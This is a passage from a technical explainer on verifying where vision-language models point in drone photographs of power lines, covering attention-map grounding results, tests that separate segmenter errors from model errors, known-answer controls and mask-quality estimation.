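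Among 26 open models with 1 to 38 billion parameters, InternVL3.5-14B had the best AP, at 31.2 percent, and InternVL3.5-38B had the best pointing accuracy, at 38.7 percent. Random maps scored 5.8 and 5.7 percent. The models clearly link words to relevant parts of the image, but even the best model's strongest attention was outside the annotated region more than 60 percent of the time. Scores didn't rise steadily with size. In the InternVL3 family, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model had a higher AP than the 38-billion-parameter model.

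The maps also tended to cover only part of the evidence. Chen and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above 0.5. For scene concepts such as actions and spatial relations, these pixels covered less than 5 percent of the annotated region.

The fixed captions make the test harder. When eight of the models wrote their own captions, their average AP rose from 27.9 to 38.8 percent and their average pointing accuracy from 35.0 to 47.8 percent, probably because models tend to mention things they recognise easily. Self-written captions are closer to the overseer's case, since the reporting model chooses its own words. But the best pointing accuracy was still only 53.2 percent, and the models' ranking changed little.

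Chen and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained further to locate objects or ground their reasoning in the image. The further training raised AP by only 0.2 points in each model, and pointing accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points. A reporting model can evidently learn to give better boxes while its attention maps stay almost the same, so the overseer shouldn't take better boxes as a sign that the model uses the image better.

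### Attention maps are uncertain too

A low VIGOR score could mean that the model used the wrong part of the image, or that the attention map doesn't show what the model used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may attend to a region without using it, or use visual evidence that attention doesn't capture. They describe their results as a measure of how well attention aligns with the evidence, not as proof of what caused a prediction.

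The paper's comparison of methods shows how large this uncertainty is. GradCAM uses gradients to estimate which parts of the image affect the output. LogitLens checks how strongly the model's internal state at each part of the image suggests the concept's word. The table gives AP in percent for three of the models.

| Model | Attention | GradCAM | LogitLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 31.2 | 17.1 | 14.7 |
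| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4 | 11.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25.2 | 19.9 | 13.8 |

The models and photographs are the same in each column, so the differences come from the method. A different one of these three models ranks first in each column.

Chen and colleagues chose attention as their main method because its maps matched the annotated regions best. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a poor map for a fault in the model, but it assumes that the models use the right regions. If a model relied on the steel tower to recognise an insulator, an accurate map would highlight the tower and score worse than a less accurate map that happened to highlight the insulator. Choosing the method with the highest score would then hide the model's reliance on the tower.

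AP also depends on the layer, starting low in a model's early layers, peaking in the middle or somewhat later, and falling sharply near the end. An overseer who looked only at the final layer might conclude that the model had ignored an insulator that earlier layers attended to closely.

The maps seem to contain some useful information. Across 16 models, VIGOR's AP correlated at 0.70 with scores on tests of hallucination, which measure whether a model describes things that aren't in the image. A common cause, such as better overall training, could explain this, so the correlation doesn't show that attending to the right region prevents hallucination. Among the eight models that wrote their own captions, caption quality correlated at only 0.18 with how well the maps matched the evidence.

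An attention map therefore can't show whether the reporting model used the insulator in an accepted mask. If the map and the mask agree, the model may still have based its answer on the age of the line, and if they disagree, the map may be wrong. A more direct test is to change the image, as Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did when they blacked out cited boxes.

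## Tests that separate the segmenter's errors from the model's

When a checker rejects a mask, the reporting model may have put its point in the wrong place, or the segmenter may have drawn the wrong region from a good point. The overseer's program can run several tests to find out which is more likely. Most need only the photograph and the original point or box, but the controls need labelled photographs.

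### Judging the point on its own

The simplest test is to have the checker judge the original point or box without the mask. The program can crop the photograph around the box, or centre a crop on the point, and ask the checker what is there. The segmenter doesn't affect this answer, so comparing it with the checker's answer for the mask gives a first idea of what changed when the point or box was converted to a mask.

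| Point or box | Mask | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | The model located the object and the segmenter outlined it |
| Accepted | Rejected | The segmenter drew the wrong extent |
| Rejected | Accepted | The segmenter repaired the prompt |
| Rejected | Rejected | The location or the claim is wrong |

This test needs one more checker call per claim, and the checker's errors make its result less reliable. If the checker judges correctly 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the two verdicts will differ for 32 percent of claims even when the conversion changed nothing (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence, but the rates over several hundred claims can show whether bad outlines or repairs are the more common problem in a pipeline. The test also misses mistakes that the checker makes both times, such as taking the same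 shadow for a crack.

### Comparing the coordinates with the mask

A program can check with arithmetic alone whether the model's point lies inside the mask. A failure is more informative than a pass, which means little because the segmenter drew the mask from that point. If the checker accepts a mask of an insulator but the point is in the sky beside it, the segmenter probably compensated for the model's misplaced point.

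For a box B and a mask M, the program can calculate the share of the mask that lies inside the box:

share = |M ∩ B| / |M|

Suppose a horizontal insulator is 200 pixels long and 20 high, and the reporting model's box is the right size but 60 pixels too far left. If SAM still outlines the whole insulator, only 70 percent of the mask is inside the box (140 / 200).

This share can't detect a box that is far too large. If the model boxes a tower 400 pixels wide and 1,000 high and SAM outlines one insulator inside it, the share is 100 percent. The program should therefore also calculate the IoU between the reported box and the tight box around the mask, which is 0.01 here (4,000 / 400,000).

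A poor fit shows that the box and the mask disagree but not which is wrong. A mask that spills from a perfect box onto the tower also has a low share. When the fit is poor, a mask that the checker accepts suggests that the segmenter repaired a bad box, and one that it rejects suggests a spill. Neither calculation can detect a tight box around the wrong insulator, because that box fits its mask perfectly.

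### Moving the prompt slightly

The program can also repeat the conversion with slightly moved points or boxes and measure how well the resulting masks agree. For n masks, the agreement is the mean IoU over all pairs:

agreement = (sum of IoU(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the original point gives a mask of one insulator disc that covers 10,000 pixels. A point slightly to the left gives a mask of 9,500 pixels, all inside the first. A point slightly to the right gives the whole string of discs, 60,000 pixels, which contains both of the other masks. The three IoUs are

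- 9,500 / 10,000 = 0.95
- 10,000 / 60,000 = 0.17
- 9,500 / 60,000 = 0.16

and their mean is 0.43. If the third mask had instead been the same disc with a slightly wider outline of 10,400 pixels, the mean would have been 0.94. The low figure tells the overseer that the extent of the mask depends on a few pixels that the reporting model probably didn't choose deliberately.

*ProSAM* (Wang, Sebastian and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such jumps. Many prompts lead SAM to an acceptable mask of the same object, and these prompts form a region. Near the edge of the region, a small change to the prompt can alter the mask a great deal. The paper describes this region in the space of SAM's prompt vectors, so it need not look like a simple patch of pixels on the photograph.

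Their remedy is to train a prompt generator with random noise, which pushes its prompts toward the middle of the region. This makes sense for producing good masks, but an overseer should use the moved points only to measure agreement, because replacing the reporting model's point with a more stable one would repair the prompt.

The prompts should be moved by about as much as the reporting model's usual errors. Rounding alone can move a point by 2 pixels in the drone photograph. SAM can process twenty new prompts in about a second.

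Twenty trials can still miss the small holes that BREPS found among good boxes. If 2 percent of nearby boxes fall into a hole, all twenty trials will miss it 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). A hole matters more if the reporting model's own box is in it, but that case is easier to detect because the mask from that box will differ from nearly all the others. The program should report the original mask's mean IoU with the rest as a separate number.

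A mask can be wrong even when agreement is high. A point in the middle of the wrong insulator will usually give a very stable mask, and a point in the sky may too if SAM repairs it the same way each time.

### Checking every candidate mask

The checker can judge all three of SAM's candidate masks, not just the one with the highest predicted IoU. For example, if it rejects the top candidate, which covers a whole tower, but accepts another that covers one insulator, the segmenter probably chose the wrong extent. If it rejects all three, the model's location is probably wrong, though the right region may instead be missing from the candidates, which is quite likely for a fine crack.

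The test requires two more checker calls. The verdict on the claim should still come from the top candidate, so that a false claim doesn't get three chances to pass. The program can report the other two verdicts as a note for the inspector.

### A second segmenter

Giving the same point or box to a second segmenter exposes errors that only the first one makes. If one returns a disc and the other returns the whole string, either the point was ambiguous or one of the segmenters failed, and the checker can judge both masks. If the masks agree, an error by just one of the segmenters is less likely.

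Agreement between two segmenters is stronger evidence the more differently they were trained. SAM 2 is a poor check on SAM because they share a prompt encoder and many training images. A network that the electricity company trained on its own labelled photographs would be a better check, though it takes more work to build. Even unrelated segmenters will outline the wrong insulator if the point is on it, so this test doesn't show whether the location is right.

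### An outline without a learned segmenter

The reporting model could also draw the outline itself. Hamdi (2026), in *LLMSeg*, shows that general vision-language models can do this without a trained segmenter. The model receives a text request and returns a box for each matching object. It then lists control points, which define a closed curve around the object:

C(u) = Σ Bᵢ(u) pᵢ

Here pᵢ are the control points, and Bᵢ(u) are fixed weights that determine how much each one affects the curve at position u. The model chooses between straight edges and smooth curves. On a smooth curve, each control point affects only four segments, so a bad point distorts only part of the outline. Fixed code then fills the curve to make the mask and moves anything outside the box to the box's edge.

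Next, the code draws the mask over the photograph and shows it to the model, which marks places to add or remove and traces them again. This happens up to eight times. In one example, the model placed 24 control points around the target, a car's spare wheel. The first mask had an IoU of 84.1 percent because it included part of the fender, and the corrections raised the IoU to 91.9 percent.

The table compares LLMSeg with SAM 3 and SAM 3 Agent, in which a language model prompts SAM 3. All figures are percentages. Cumulative IoU is the total shared area divided by the total covered area over all images, so large objects count for more.

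| Test | Measure | LLMSeg | SAM 3 Agent | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg, validation | Mean IoU | 69.6 | 72.4 | 13.1 |
| ReasonSeg, validation | Cumulative IoU | 71.5 | 62.0 | 9.9 |
| RefCOCO, validation | Mean IoU | 71.6 | 75.3 | 38.7 |
| LVIS | Mask average precision | 47.2 | 50.9 | 62.2 |
| COCO | Mask average precision | 50.5 | 42.0 | 59.2 |

LLMSeg uses Gemini-3.7-Flash throughout. The Agent uses it on the first three rows and Gemma-4-31B on LVIS and COCO. SAM 3 does very badly on ReasonSeg because the requests there are whole sentences rather than short phrases.

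LLMSeg makes it easier to attribute an error. Its mask can't extend beyond the box, so the code can't turn a box around empty sky into a mask of the insulator next to it. The quality of the mask also depends heavily on the language model. Across the same three language models, LLMSeg's mean IoU on ReasonSeg ranged from 56.2 to 69.4 percent, while SAM 3 Agent's stayed between 72.4 and 73.1 percent. Hamdi attributes the Agent's narrow range to SAM 3, which draws the masks regardless of which language model is used. But with six other models, for which Hamdi quotes results from *SAM 3*, the Agent's mean IoU on the same images ranged from 62.2 to 77.0 percent.

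A bad outline still doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. For example, the model may have found the insulator but been unable to trace it. Across 21 models, final mean IoU on ReasonSeg ranged from 14.2 to 72.9 percent, and scores on other public benchmarks predicted this score poorly. Eleven of the 21 models scored lower after looking at the overlay and correcting it. The coordinates and corrections are readable, but Hamdi cautions that they are not verified explanations of the model's reasoning.

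LLMSeg's masks are also less precise than SAM 3's. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the two models have similar average precision on COCO (80.0 percent for LLMSeg and 81.3 percent for SAM 3). At 0.9, LLMSeg scores 16.4 percent on both COCO and LVIS, while SAM 3 scores 24.3 percent on COCO and 42.5 percent on LVIS. These figures come from only 62 COCO and 48 LVIS images, but the failures Hamdi shows are consistent with them. LLMSeg does badly on thin structures such as blood vessels in the eye, so it would probably trace a crack badly too.

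LLMSeg is also slow. In Hamdi's comparison on ReasonSeg, it took a median of 153 seconds per image, while the Agent took 11, both with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

An overseer could use the idea as a test without replacing SAM. The reporting model would trace a single outline inside its own box, and the program would compare that outline with SAM's mask. An IoU well below 0.5 would suggest that SAM had outlined something other than the object the model was reporting. Hamdi's system starts from text and finds its own boxes, so this version would need testing first.

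### Controls with known answers

None of these tests measures how often the checker accepts a false claim. To estimate this false acceptance rate, the overseer needs cases where the right answer is known to be "reject".

Random points are the easiest control to set up. The program keeps the claim "cracked insulator", replaces the model's point with a random one and runs the rest of the chain as usual. If the chain accepts nearly as many random points as real ones, the verdict hardly depends on where the model pointed. But most random points fall on sky or steel, so this test is too easy to pass. Points on intact insulators make a harder test, though someone has to find the insulators first.

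Another control pairs a correct region with a false label. The program gives the checker a reference mask of an intact insulator, with the claim that the insulator is cracked. Neither the reporting model nor the segmenter is involved, so every acceptance is the checker's error.

Tests can also use masks with known errors. *Audit After Segmentation* (2026), which assesses masks of objects that a text request describes in videos with sound, builds a graded set of them. It starts from perfect masks and makes worse ones by cutting pieces out or shaving off the edges. It also includes masks of entirely wrong objects, favouring those whose boxes overlap most with the correct object's box. An overseer could use a set like this to learn, for example, that a checker rejects nearly all wrong objects but accepts most masks with a piece missing.

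A third kind of control is a request whose correct mask is empty. Hamdi counts only 4 of these among ReasonSeg's 200 validation items, 2 among its 779 test items and none in RefCOCO, so a system that always returns a mask loses almost no score on these benchmarks. Such requests make up 46 percent of the items in LVIS, 51 percent in COCO and 85 percent in SA-Co/Gold, but the overseer needs them for photographs of power lines.

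*Conversational Image Segmentation* uses a vision-language model to generate large numbers of requests that sound plausible for an image but match nothing in it. Some name an absent object that would suit the scene, such as a wine glass at a dinner table without one. Others give a present object the wrong property, such as a wooden chair when the chair is metal, or a free seat when boxes cover the chair. For each request, the model also names what makes it tempting. The paper then uses a separate prompt to check whether the described thing is visible, with instructions to count a wrong colour or relation as absent.

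For power lines, a request of the first kind could ask for a bird's nest on a tower that has none. A request of the second kind, which is closer to the mistakes that matter, could ask for the cracked insulator in a photograph where all six are intact.

People should confirm these controls before the overseer relies on them. In the same project, the model that checked ordinary pairs of requests and masks agreed with human reviewers on only about 70 percent of examples. The reviewers could see the model's suggested verdict, which may have raised the agreement, but they also had to reject duplicates that the model had no reason to reject. The paper gives no agreement figure for the empty requests. It trains a segmenter on them and shows pictures in which the segmenter stops producing false masks, but does not report how often this happens.

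Empty requests test the reporting model and the checker separately. Suppose the overseer sends 300 of them and the reporting model gives a point for 200. The model has failed on 67 percent. SAM draws a mask for each of the 200 points, and the checker accepts 24 of the masks. The checker's false acceptance rate is 12 percent, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence.

The overseer can use this rate to estimate how many masks in ordinary operation really support their claims. Let a be the share that the checker accepts, t its acceptance rate on correct masks with true labels, and f its false acceptance rate. The share of good masks, g, then follows from

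a = t × g + f × (1 − g), so g = (a − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the checker accepts 90 percent of good masks (t), 12 percent of bad masks (f), and 75 percent of ordinary masks. Then about 81 percent of the ordinary masks are good, because (0.75 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) = 0.63 / 0.78. That 81 percent is not the share of correct locations, because it includes good masks that the segmenter produced from wrong locations.

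The estimate depends on whether the controls resemble the reporting model's real mistakes. If the checker accepts 40 percent of the real mistakes because the same shadows cause it to err too, only 70 percent of the masks are good (0.35 / 0.50). Having an inspector check a few hundred ordinary claims by eye would show which figure is closer.

### Estimating mask quality without a reference

Controls give average error rates, but the overseer would also like a quality score for each new mask. The easiest score to obtain is the segmenter's own confidence. *Seeing as Humans Do* (2026), which trains segmenters without human labels, filters masks by a weighted sum of the segmenter's average confidence over the mask's pixels and the share of the mask's boundary where that confidence changes sharply. Both can be high for a neat mask of the wrong insulator, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the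 claim is correct.

SAM's predicted IoU has the same weakness, but the overseer can calibrate it on labelled photographs. A score is calibrated if masks with a predicted IoU of 0.9 have a true IoU of 0.9 on average. Suppose 200 masks have a score of 0.95. 140 fit the intended object with an IoU of 0.93, and 60 cover the wrong extent, with an IoU of 0.30. The true average is 0.74, so the program should treat a score of 0.95 as 0.74. This correction holds on average for similar photographs and prompts, but it can't identify the 60 bad masks. The true IoU must also be measured against the intended object. If it were measured against whichever object each mask fits best, the scores could look well calibrated even though 30% of the masks had the wrong extent.

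Other systems use a separate model trained to predict mask quality. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) describes SegAE, which takes a CT scan, a mask and an organ's name, and predicts the mask's Dice score against the true mask. Because the name is an input, SegAE can in principle give a low score to a clean mask of the wrong organ. A similar model for power lines would need many masks of known quality for training, and its predictions would be reliable only for images and names like those it was trained on.

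*SegAssess* (2025) predicts, for each pixel in a satellite or aerial image, whether the mask rightly or wrongly includes it or leaves it out. An overseer could then see that the error is a strip of tower along one edge. But SegAssess is built on SAM, so it may miss the errors that SAM tends to make.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), which outlines cell nuclei in brain images, states that fully automatic quality assessment of individual objects is impossible in general. It is possible in this case because fluorescent markers independently show where the cells are, a second signal that an ordinary drone photograph lacks.

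Conformal methods do give a guarantee, in the form of a range. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025) applies one to medical segmentation. It first estimates a mask's quality by using the mask as a correct example to segment reference images, then comparing the results with those images' true masks. If the mask is bad, the results should match poorly. The conformal step then turns the estimate into an interval that contains the true score with a probability the user chooses. The paper tests the method on ten medical imaging tasks.

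In its simplest form, the conformal step needs n labelled cases that were not used to build the estimator. For each case, the program records the error |q − q̂|, where q is the true quality and q̂ the estimate. For a 90 percent guarantee, it sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th error. If that error is 0.12 and a new mask has an estimated Dice of 0.85, the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.97.

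The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that it could have come from the same set. A new camera, a new reporting model or a different type of insulator could break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so the interval may miss the true score for 10 percent of photographs, and these could include most of the fine cracks. It does not hold separately for the masks that the checker accepts unless the overseer calibrates on accepted masks alone.

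Wrong extents can make the interval too wide to be useful even when the guarantee holds. Suppose the estimator can't distinguish a disc from a whole string, so it is off by 0.6 in 30 of the 99 labelled cases. The 90th smallest error is then 0.6, and the interval for an estimate of 0.85 runs from 0.25 to 1.
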